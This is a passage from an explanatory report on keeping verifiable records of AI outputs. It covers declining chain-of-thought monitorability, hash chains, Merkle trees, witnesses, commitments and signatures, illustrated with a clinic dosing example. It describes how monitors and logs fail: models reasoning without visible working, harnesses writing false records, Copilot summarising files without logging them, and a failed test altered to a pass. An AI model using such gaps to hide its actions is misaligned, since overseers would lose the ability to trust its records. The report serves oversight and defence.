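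*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests exaggerate the problem, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might set out the steps it really used and leave out what prompted them, much as a doctor's note can give the true grounds for a diagnosis without recording that a colleague suggested it. The paper's experiments used fairly small models, so they don't show how often this is true of the largest ones. Even if the stated steps are genuine, the omission matters to an investigator, who needs to know if a leaked answer key led to the answer.

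Results on multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to how models reason on harder tasks. A model can often answer such questions with little written reasoning, whereas a long and difficult task forces it to write out more of its work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested leading models on difficult problems. It measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. The models did well on both. The method measures what models do by default, and the researchers recommend using it alongside tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

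### The decline during 2026

Those results are now more than a year old, and newer models seem to write less informative reasoning. Researchers use the term monitorability, which the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute (AISI) is a research body within the British government.

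In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything there. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that it was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than previous models, which OpenAI says it didn't intend. The Stack reported that an independent review by AISI also found Astra more opaque than its predecessors.

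A team that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), concludes that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The team's study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how well models reason without writing anything and how well they control what they write. Better basic training on text improved the first ability, and later stages of training could improve the second. The team calls both measures imperfect.

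AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives one of the figures. Without writing out any working, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

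That figure shows what a model can do without writing, but not how often models skip the writing in ordinary use. Still, choosing a dose is far easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a model with this ability could settle on "twice a day" without writing down how it got there, even if nobody had trained it to hide anything.

Raw reasoning is therefore better evidence that something happened than that it didn't. If the clinic's file contains "three times a day" followed by a correction, the model did write the wrong dose and then change it. But the model may have used a leaked document or a forbidden shortcut without leaving any sign of it in the file. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that innocent-looking reasoning isn't strong evidence that a model is safe. An investigator would want the request, the answer and a list of what the model did, as well as the reasoning.

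### The comparison with amended records

A company that keeps the raw reasoning and shows users a cleaned copy follows part of the health records norm. It preserves the original and protects readers from material that could mislead or harm them, as with the misfiled X-ray.

The reader gets much less notice than Medicare or the FDA would require for an amended record. Anthropic tells developers that the text is a summary, but the summary doesn't mark where the second model dropped or softened a sentence, except that encrypted blocks for safety-related passages show the developer that something is missing. The product's users may not know that anything is missing unless the developer chooses to display it.

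Readers of the summary also can't trace it back to the original reasoning. A Medicare reviewer can read the words under a doctor's strike-through, but a customer gets only a token count and perhaps an encrypted block. This matters more than it would with an ordinary correction because the model keeps using its full reasoning as the conversation continues. If a nurse asks about a dose and the summariser leaves out a passage questioning it, that passage can still affect the model's next answer, and the nurse, who sees only the summary, won't know it exists.

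Outsiders can't check the summaries either. Anthropic says they preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but a customer has nothing to compare them with. AISI's review of Astra was an outside check, and The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that under the EU's code of practice, developers' reports on monitorability go to the European AI Office. But both concern how easy a model is to monitor in general, so the clinic couldn't use them to check whether a particular summary matched the reasoning behind a particular answer. Even if the company handed over the full reasoning after an accident, the clinic would still need a way to confirm that it was what the model wrote at the time.

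## What can a tamper-evident log prove, and what can it not?

An AI company may have the only copy of what its model wrote, and a court may later judge the company by that copy. The clinic is in the same position when a patient asks what its software wrote about her dose. Passwords keep outsiders out of a log, but they don't stop the organisation that keeps the log (its operator) from changing an entry. The operator has all the passwords and may have a reason to make the change.

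A tamper-evident log lets somebody other than the operator discover that an entry was changed, but it doesn't stop the operator from changing it. Researchers worked out the main methods between the 1990s and 2009, and the AI logging systems of 2026 reuse them.

### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash. If someone changes "twice" to "once" in the clinic's draft, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same hash as the original draft. A person who notes the draft's hash on Monday can therefore check on Friday whether the clinic is showing the same draft, even if she kept no copy.

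A hash chain extends this to a whole log. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash of entry 4 = H(hash of entry 3, text of entry 4)

Suppose the log has eight entries and the draft with the wrong dose is entry 3. If somebody edits the draft, it no longer matches its stored hash. Updating that hash breaks the match with entry 4, updating entry 4 breaks the match with entry 5, and so on to the end. Deleting or swapping entries also causes a mismatch.

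The operator can get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 3 onwards, which takes a computer a fraction of a second and produces a valid chain with a false entry in it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a log of what AI systems had permission to do, acknowledges that if a privileged user rewrites the whole log, the rewrite can be detected only by comparing it with a hash stored elsewhere. If the clinic had sent the hash of entry 8 to an outsider before the edit, the last hash in the rewritten chain would not match the outsider's copy. That one hash is enough to reveal a change to any of the eight entries, because it depends on all of them.

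A hash chain held only by the operator can still reveal tampering by people who can't recalculate its hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs whose hashes depended on a secret key. The attempts included edits, deletions, swaps and forged hashes, and the software detected all of them. However, the attacker in these tests didn't have the key, as an operator would, so the results don't help settle a dispute with the operator.

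### Keys that the machine destroys

If the logging computer keeps a secret key, an intruder who takes over the computer can use the key to forge entries from before the break-in. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a solution. The logging computer and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same key. For each entry, the logging computer calculates an authentication code from the chain's latest hash and the current key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and permanently deletes the old one.

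Nobody can reverse a hash function, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work out the key for entry 499. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every code. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, who worked on the same problem at about the same time, called this property forward integrity.

The intruder can still delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements, so the trusted computer will detect the gap when it next receives the log. When the log is finished, the computer keeping it writes a closing entry and destroys the last key, so that no one can cut off the end and close the log again at an earlier point. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can't prevent deletion. Preventing it takes something physical, such as paper or a disc that can be written only once. They mention that Cliff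 Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

This method protects an honest clinic from a hacker, or from an employee who gains access a year later. A dishonest clinic can still deceive a patient, because it can copy the first key before the software deletes it and then forge any entry. Kelsey himself wrote on a mailing list that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", as quoted in a reply by Travis H. (2006), *Interesting bit of a quote*.

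### A tree of eight entries

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach assume that nobody can trust the operator at any point. The operator writes the log, signs it and regularly hands out one hash that covers everything in it. Outsiders can then demand proof that a particular entry is still in the log, and that today's log contains everything yesterday's did. A hash chain can provide both proofs, but the person checking has to follow it link by link. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead, which makes the proofs much shorter.

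A toy hash function, simple enough to compute by hand, shows how the tree works. It combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the eight entries have the hashes 12, 47, 58, 30, 61, 08, 93 and 25. The clinic's draft, "Take 20 mg twice a day," is entry 3, with the hash 58.

| Entries covered | Calculation | Hash |
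|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365 | 65 |
| 3–4 | 3 × 58 + 7 × 30 = 384 | 84 |
| 5–6 | 3 × 61 + 7 × 8 = 239 | 39 |
| 7–8 | 3 × 93 + 7 × 25 = 454 | 54 |
| 1–4 | 3 × 65 + 7 × 84 = 783 | 83 |
| 5–8 | 3 × 39 + 7 × 54 = 495 | 95 |
| 1–8 | 3 × 83 + 7 × 95 = 914 | 14 |

The last hash, 14, is the root of the tree. The clinic gives it to an outside auditor.

Later the auditor wants to check that the draft is in the log. The clinic sends her the draft and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: 30, 65 and 95. She hashes the draft herself and gets 58. Combining 58 with 30 gives 84, combining 65 with 84 gives 83, and combining 83 with 95 gives 14, which matches the root she already has. She doesn't see any of the other seven entries, which is useful if they concern other patients.

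Suppose the clinic secretly changes "twice" to "once" in entry 3, and the new text has the hash 59. The hash for entries 3–4 becomes 87, the hash for entries 1–4 becomes 04, and the root becomes 77. The auditor has the old root, 14, in her notes, so the clinic can't pass off the new text as the old entry.

Adding entries to a log also changes its root. Suppose the auditor had received her first root when the log held only six entries. That root combines 83 (entries 1–4) with 39 (entries 5–6), which gives 22. Two entries later the root is 14, and she can't tell from the two roots whether the clinic only added entries or also changed earlier ones. She asks for a consistency proof, and the clinic sends 83, 39 and 54 (entries 7–8). She combines 83 with 39 and gets the old root, 22. She then combines 39 with 54 to get 95, and 83 with 95 to get the new root, 14. The same hashes for the first six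 entries produce both roots, so the clinic has only added to the log.

If the clinic had changed entry 3 in the meantime, the new root would be 77 and the proof would fail. Sending 83 for the first four entries would reproduce the old root, 22, but give 14 instead of 77 for the new one. Sending 04 would give 77 for the new root, but 85 instead of 22 for the old one. With two-digit hashes, the clinic could try other numbers until some fit both roots. This isn't feasible with SHA-256, which has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values.

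Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20. At 32 bytes each, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach give the proof size as 3 KB in their prototype and 800 MB for an ordinary hash chain. The hashes alone would take up less than 1 KB, so the prototype's proofs must have included other data.

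These proofs expose tampering only if someone asks for them. An operator who knows that nobody will check an entry, or any root that covers it, can change that entry without being caught.

### Witnesses and public logs

The clinic could also cheat by keeping two complete logs and giving the auditor the root of one, 14, and the patient's lawyer the root of the other, 77. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency test, so neither the auditor nor the lawyer could detect the cheating alone. They would detect it as soon as they compared the two roots.

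Website security already has a system for making such comparisons. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches for the site. A careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of these certificates, which anyone can check for suspicious ones. According to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for the actions of AI systems, Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

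Under this standard, the log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate as a receipt. The IETF draft *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains that anyone who has seen the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and that failure to supply one is evidence against the log. AI companies could give users similar receipts. If Character.AI had sent users a signed hash of each of the model's original replies, Megan Garcia's lawyers could have asked the company to produce texts that matched the hashes. The company could still have refused or lost the texts, but it couldn't have passed off other texts as the originals.

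A witness is an independent party that keeps the latest root and demands a consistency proof before it accepts a new one. It doesn't need to see the entries. If the auditor and the lawyer both check their roots with the same honest witness, the clinic can't maintain two versions of its log. Alternatively, Crosby and Wallach suggest that people who receive roots pass them on to several auditors, who compare them. This works if the roots reach at least one honest auditor.

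In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these layers one at a time. Their system logs the actions of AI agents, models that use tools such as databases to carry out long tasks. They altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and recorded how often the software detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and outside copy of roots |
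|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. With only ten positions per test, these percentages mainly confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts. The bottom row matters most for disputes with an operator, because nothing in the log showed that a second version existed.

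Agent Flight Recorder stores its roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Using measured transaction costs and assumed prices, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that covering 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for tampering, because the operator can freely rewrite events until their root is on the blockchain. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave about 100 seconds. Batches of ten reduce that to about ten seconds and raise the estimated total on the cheaper network to $22.95.

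A blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties did agree on one. A clinic and its AI supplier can name a witness in the contract they already sign. Patients have no such contract with the supplier, so they would benefit more from roots the supplier publishes.

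Once a witness has the root, the log can prove that a particular text was in it by a particular time. The clinic could still write a false correction today, but it couldn't backdate the correction by inserting it into last month's log. The clinic also has to keep the text, because the root can show that the log once existed but can't be used to recover a lost draft.

### False entries

None of these methods guarantees that an entry is true. A harness is the software that runs an AI agent. It passes messages between the model and its tools, and records what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote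 them.

Careful readers couldn't reliably spot altered records either. In another test, the researchers altered one place in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to find the altered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. The human panel caught 37% of the altered records.

The researchers did much better by keeping a second log outside the harness, where messages passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two logs revealed all 28 false records. In a later test, with comparison rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test under the original rules, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because it didn't allow for a harmless feature of how runs ended.

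A second log can contain the same false entry as the first if someone falsifies the data before either log records it. In one experiment, software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log of the model's messages. The researchers caught this in all 11 cases only because they also recorded whether each program had succeeded.

A tamper-evident log doesn't prove that a text came from the model. In *NovaFabric*, which presents a system for sealing records of AI agents, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. A clinic's staff could write a reply themselves, log it as the model's, and get a valid proof that the entry never changed. The clinic's signature proves that the clinic vouched for the text, not that the model wrote it.

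The provider's stored copy can help show whether a log entry matches what the model produced. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of all 708 model calls in a set of runs, and each was identical to the copy in their second log. If the clinic's log and the provider's copy both contain "twice a day", the clinic probably didn't invent it. But the check is only as independent as the two companies are of each other. When the provider's own log is in dispute, as in the Character.AI case, the outside copy has to come from the customer or the user.

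### Missing entries

A log also can't prove that it is complete. Zhao (2026) shows this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. In one, an AI agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third email without permission and doesn't log it. The agent's log, signatures, hash chain and any root that a witness has stored are identical in both cases. Someone who reads only the log can't tell which history happened, so they can't conclude that the agent always had permission.

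Zhao applies this to an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail server recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The mail server's record reveals the discrepancy but not its cause. Zhao adds that a single unapproved email would disprove the firm's claim, provided the list of approvals is complete, but no number of correct entries in the agent's own log can prove it.

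Log entries go missing in real systems without anyone tampering. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, left some of the model's requests out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. The harness accepts only one request per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model again, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to keep raw output, because the record looks complete even though the model's original reply is missing.

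The best-known commercial case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Its audit log is supposed to show which files Copilot has opened for which user. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, by the security company Pistachio, reports that the company found on 4 July 2025 that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging that it had opened it. A user could cause this deliberately with a simple request, but it could also happen by accident. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* credits the discovery to Zack Korman, Pistachio's chief technology officer.

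Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that it would finish fixing it on 17 August and didn't plan to inform customers. Korman later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier. An incident database entry, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), lists no specific harm. But the missing log entries would hide any harm, and an organisation that used Copilot before the fix can't recover them. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because the log would still have passed verification without the missing records.

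A related product, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, had a similar problem soon afterwards. Companies use it to build their own AI agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports for the monitoring company Datadog that in late August 2025 the product wasn't logging four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. They included removing an agent's login requirement and turning off a separate log of its conversations. Someone could therefore have disabled the conversation log without leaving a trace in the administrative log. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four by October, but by November it had become unreliable again for two of them. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

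Both companies found the gaps by doing something the log should have recorded, then checking whether it had. Knowles waited 24 hours to rule out a delay. A clinic can test its own AI log the same way by sending a test request every week, which takes little effort and doesn't depend on the supplier's cooperation. But a test finds only the gaps it happens to trigger, and Datadog's retests show why one successful test isn't enough.

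Certificate Transparency uses incentives to encourage complete logging. Laurie and colleagues intend for browsers to eventually reject any certificate that isn't in a log, which would make an unlogged certificate useless to the authority that issued it. A hospital could similarly set its record system to reject AI text that arrives without a log receipt. The supplier would then have to log every draft it wanted doctors to use. This wouldn't catch text that a doctor copies from an ordinary chatbot or drafts that the system discards before anyone sees them.

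### Speed, storage and crashes

Most commercial AI products don't yet use these methods. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tools for recording AI activity in June 2026 and found none that made stored records tamper-evident. He also found that Amazon Bedrock's log of requests and replies has no signatures or hash chain for individual records. Amazon offers an integrity check for a different log, which doesn't contain the text of prompts and replies. Dai and colleagues examined 16 programs for running AI agents and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program.

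Computing time isn't a good reason to avoid keeping a tamper-evident log. Adding an event to Agent Flight Recorder typically took about 48 millionths of a second, compared with 20 for a plain log. The slowest 1% took 30 thousandths of a second or more, because the software signs a root for each batch. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272, so a million events would need about half a gigabyte. These results come mostly from simulated events on one computer. The system deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

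The second log in *Hearsay* needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version.

Collecting records from many computers at once was harder. Seyedkazemi Ardebili ran NovaFabric with 314 machines in ten regions. It lost no records, but it never accepted more than 61.6 per second, and the slowest 1% of requests took 26.8 seconds or longer. In a separate test, NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or an outside tool, but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the test scenarios specified. It also rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried. A system can therefore detect tampering with its records while missing about a third of the kinds of evidence it should have recorded.

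The slowest step is making sure a record survives a crash. When a program writes to a file, the computer normally holds the data in temporary memory for a moment before saving it to disk. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built and tested a log of an AI safety filter's decisions. When the software answered before the disk had saved the record, it handled 27,193 requests per second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for the disk each time, it handled only about 242 per second, with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds.

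The slower setting would still be fast enough for a hospital, since 242 requests per second is about 20 million a day on a single computer. A large chatbot company would need many such logs or would have to save records in groups. Beshane's system attaches a signed receipt to each answer that shows whether the software had waited for the disk to save the record. On restarting, the system discards a half-written final record, but it will not open a log with a damaged record or a gap in the numbering. Checking and sorting 100,000 records took about one second.

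If a clinic's software shows a patient "Take 20 mg twice a day" and crashes before saving the entry, the patient has read an instruction that is missing from the log. Saving the entry before showing the text is safer, because an investigator can still find the text after a crash. But the software could also crash before the text appears, so the log needs a separate entry to confirm that the patient saw it.

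## How can one record tie together the original, the edit and what the reader saw?

A paired record links a raw output to its edits and to the displayed output. An investigator could use it to trace what the clinic's patient read, "Take 20 mg once a day. Take it with food," back through the nurse's edit and the filter's edit to the model's "twice a day". If a log held the same texts as unrelated entries, nobody could tell which draft became which instruction, because a busy clinic produces many similar sentences.

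### The fields

The paired record consists of several log entries that share a record number. Software writes one entry when the model finishes its draft, one for each edit, and one when the text appears on the patient's screen. The entries are separate because the nurse edits the text minutes after the model drafts it, and nobody may change an earlier entry.

| Field | Model's draft | Filter's edit | Nurse's edit | Display |
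|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | 7041 | 7041 | 7041 | 7041 |
| Text before | None | "Take 20 mg twice a day." | "Take 20 mg once a day." | "Take 20 mg once a day. Take it with food." |
| Text after | "Take 20 mg twice a day." | "Take 20 mg once a day." | "Take 20 mg once a day. Take it with food." | Unchanged |
| Author | Model, version 4.1 | Dose filter, version 2.3 | Nurse, staff number 118 | Patient app, version 9 |
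| Rule | Instruction template 7 | Dose must match the prescription | Nurse reviews before release | Show only approved text |
| Reason | Clinic's request | Prescription is for once a day | Drug can upset an empty stomach | Patient opened the message |
| Time | 09:14:02 | 09:14:03 | 09:21:40 | 11:05:12 |
| Link | Hash of previous log entry | Hash of previous log entry | Hash of previous log entry | Hash of previous log entry |

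The "text before" field reveals unrecorded edits, even though it looks redundant. Suppose a colleague changes "with food" to "before food" in a program that keeps no record. The text on the patient's screen then doesn't match the text the nurse left, so the investigator knows that somebody or something changed it in between, but not who.

The rule is the policy that permits an edit, and the reason is the fact that triggered it. If the filter changed a correct dose because the clinic had an outdated prescription on file, the reason was wrong but the rule was fine, so an engineer would fix the prescription data and leave the filter alone. Software can fill in both fields automatically, but a nurse who has to explain every edit, even to punctuation, will soon type "edit" each time. The clinic could ask her for a reason only when she changes a drug, a dose or a time.

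A paired record needs at least a reference to the prompt template and settings in use at the time, because the model's name and version aren't enough to explain its behaviour. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a framework from Brown University, describes an invented medical scribe called NoteAssist. A hospital notices that patients with abnormal test results are getting late follow-up, and that their doctors often used NoteAssist. To find out whether the scribe contributed, the hospital needs to know which version was running, which prompt template and settings it used, and how often doctors accepted its text with few changes. Many organisations keep these details spread across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

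### Where to capture the text

Software has to save the raw output after the model finishes and before any filter runs. If the filter runs on the provider's servers, only the provider can do this, because the clinic receives the text after it has been filtered. The nurse then edits the text in the clinic's record system, and the patient reads it on a phone, so three companies may each hold part of the record.

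Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company could share a signed pointer instead of opening its logs to others. The pointer gives the location and number of a log entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash. The clinic could keep the provider's pointer in its own record and ask for the text only if a dispute arose.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed internet standard for logging AI agents, recommends that a component other than the agent write the log in more trusted deployments. This component could be a gateway that has its own signing key and handles all the agent's messages. It would be similar to the second log that caught false records in *Hearsay*. But a gateway at the clinic receives only what the provider sends, so it can't record the original draft if the provider's filter has already changed it.

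When a nurse copies an AI draft from one program into another, the clipboard normally carries the words but not the record number, so the receiving program treats the text as hers. Police officers who paste a Draft One narrative into another company's system lose the link to the original record in the same way. The receiving program could hash the pasted text and search the log for a match, but changing even one comma before copying would prevent a match. A button that transfers the text and its record number together is more reliable. The program should record the source of any pasted text as unknown instead of crediting the nurse.

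A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, can survive copying because it is part of the text. Ordinary watermarks are also designed to survive edits, so somebody can change an important word and the text will still look like the model's work. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a pattern that survives edits with one that edits disrupt. Its detector classifies a text as intact, tampered with or unmarked. In tests on two models, it detected tampering more often than the methods it was compared with.

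A detector could help when the paired record is missing, but it can't replace that record. It can indicate that someone changed a text but can't recover the earlier words or identify who changed them. Statistical patterns also need a fair amount of text to show up, so a six-word dose instruction is probably too short.

### A commitment and a receipt

The clinic may want to give the patient proof of what the model wrote without showing her the wrong dose, which she might follow. It can give her a commitment, a hash of the text combined with a secret random value, which fixes the text without revealing it.

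A toy version can be done by hand. It adds up the alphabet positions of all the letters in the text, from 1 for A to 26 for Z, and ignores the numerals. It then adds the random value, squares the total and keeps the last four digits.

| Version | Letter total | Random value | Sum | Sum squared | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | 148 | 419 | 567 | 321,489 | 1489 |
| After the filter's edit | 125 | 238 | 363 | 131,769 | 1769 |
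| After the nurse's edit | 291 | 506 | 797 | 635,209 | 5209 |

The clinic puts the three commitments in its log and keeps the texts and random values in a separate, protected store. It sends the patient a signed receipt with the commitments, the time and the log position. It also sends her 506, the random value for the text on her screen, so her phone can immediately check that this text produces 5209. The clinic keeps 419 and 238 secret.

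Suppose the patient falls ill and an investigator asks the clinic to open the commitment 1489. The clinic hands over "Take 20 mg twice a day" and the number 419. The investigator repeats the calculation, gets 1489 and finds the same number on the patient's receipt. If the clinic can't or won't produce the draft, the receipt still proves that the clinic logged one.

The random value protects the draft from guessing. Without it, the clinic would square 148 and get the commitment 1904. Anyone who suspected the hidden word was either "once" or "twice" could try both. "Once" gives 5625 and "twice" gives 1904, so they would know it was "twice". Real hash functions have the same weakness, because anyone can run them and a computer can test a huge number of short sentences.

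With the random value included, the guesser can't tell whether the text says "once" or "twice". "Twice" with 419 produces 1489, but so does "once" with 442, since both add up to 567. In the toy version, this also lets the clinic cheat by opening 1489 as "once" and claiming the random value was 442. With SHA-256 and a 32-byte random value, nobody knows a practical way to find a different text and value that produce the same commitment.

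Published designs don't always include this protection. Sharif's draft uses plain SHA-256 hashes of inputs and outputs to protect privacy. These hide a long, unpredictable text quite well, but not a short, guessable one such as a dose instruction. *MemMark* (2026), which tracks how an AI agent's long-term memory changes, puts a fresh random value into the commitment for each decision it samples, then combines the commitments in a hash tree and signs the root.

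### Destroying the text but keeping the log

The clinic's log contains commitments instead of texts, so the clinic can later destroy the draft without damaging the log. To do this, it deletes "Take 20 mg twice a day" and the number 419 from the protected store. The log entry still contains 1489, all the later hashes still match, and the patient's receipt is still valid, but nobody can open the commitment any more. Data protection law may still treat 1489 as personal data.

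The clinic has to delete the random value along with the text, because anyone who finds the value can test "once" and "twice" again. It also has to check whether other fields reveal the edit. A reader who sees the reason "Prescription is for once a day" can tell roughly what the filter changed, so the reason needs its own commitment, with its wording kept in the protected store.

Deletion is harder to handle if the log's hashes are computed directly from each entry's full content. Sharif's draft replaces a deleted record with a tombstone, a stub that keeps the record's number, time and link to the previous record. The tombstone doesn't match the hash in the next record, so the software must also store the old hash and accept the mismatch. An auditor can then see that a record used to be there, but can't check whether the tombstone's time is the original one. With commitments, the entry itself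 never changes, so an auditor can still check the time, author and rule.

### Signatures that survive an edit

A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one letter has changed. So if a provider signs its model's replies, a filter that then masks a patient's name invalidates the signature.

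Cryptographers have designed signatures that stay valid after certain changes to the signed text. *Redactable vs. Sanitizable Signatures* (Samelin, Poehls and colleagues, 2012) explains that a redactable signature lets people remove blocks of the text, while a sanitizable signature lets them replace permitted blocks with any text they like.

Commitments are enough to build a simple redactable signature. The provider splits a reply into blocks, makes a commitment to each and signs the list of commitments. To remove the patient's name, the clinic deletes that block and its random value but leaves its commitment in the list. Anyone who receives the shortened text can check the remaining blocks against the list and see where a block is missing. Some more elaborate schemes, useful for keeping secrets, also hide that anything is missing, which makes them unsuitable for a paired record because it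 should make changes visible.

With a sanitizable signature, the signer decides in advance which blocks of the text may change and who may change them. The provider could sign the dose instruction with an empty block at the end for the nurse. She could fill it with "Take it with food" and the signature would remain valid, but if she changed the dose, the signature check would fail.

A reader may still want to know whether the provider or the nurse produced the version in front of them. In *Non-Interactive Public Accountability for Sanitizable Signatures*, Brzuska, Pöhls and Samelin define a property that lets any third party find out. They introduced it because the original notion of accountability for sanitizable signatures didn't satisfy European legal standards.

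These signatures are better than a second copy when the original shouldn't be shared or kept. Suppose the clinic sends researchers 10,000 replies with the patients' names removed. The researchers can verify, without seeing the unredacted replies, that everything else is the provider's text. Internet engineers are working on something similar for agent records. Slides from an Internet Engineering Task Force meeting describe removing one reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the record.

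Two copies are better than a sanitizable signature when people will argue about the changed words. If the provider marked the dose as a changeable block, the filter could replace "twice" with "once" and the signature would still verify, but the model's original word would be lost. Sanitizable signatures also don't suit a doctor who rewrites a whole note, since the signer would have to permit changes everywhere.

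### Did the model write the stored original?

The clinic could have invented a text before committing to it, just as it could log a false entry. An outsider who doesn't trust the clinic needs evidence from the provider, from the computer that ran the model, or from running the model again.

**Provider signatures.** *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that providers attach a signed statement to each reply that links the hash of the request to the hash of the reply. If the provider denied that its model had written "twice a day", the clinic could produce the signature. The rest of the reply keeps its usual format, so existing software wouldn't need much change.

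AEX also covers edits before delivery. The provider signs a receipt for the original output, and whoever changes the output signs another that ties the version before the change to the version after it. Together, the receipts must link the original to the delivered text without gaps. The clinic could therefore verify, without seeing the earlier version, that a filter had changed the reply. If a changed reply arrives in pieces, the clinic gets no proof until the last piece arrives.

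Guan recommends adding a random value to each request because short texts are easy to guess. But the formula for the output hash doesn't include that value when a reply arrives in one piece, so a short reply is protected from guessing only if the response also contains something unpredictable, such as a random identifier.

The signature proves only that the provider sent the reply, not which model produced it. Guan cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. They found 17 such services in 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the access points they tested failed a check of the model's identity. A service like this could validly sign every reply, even those from a different model than the one it claims to offer.

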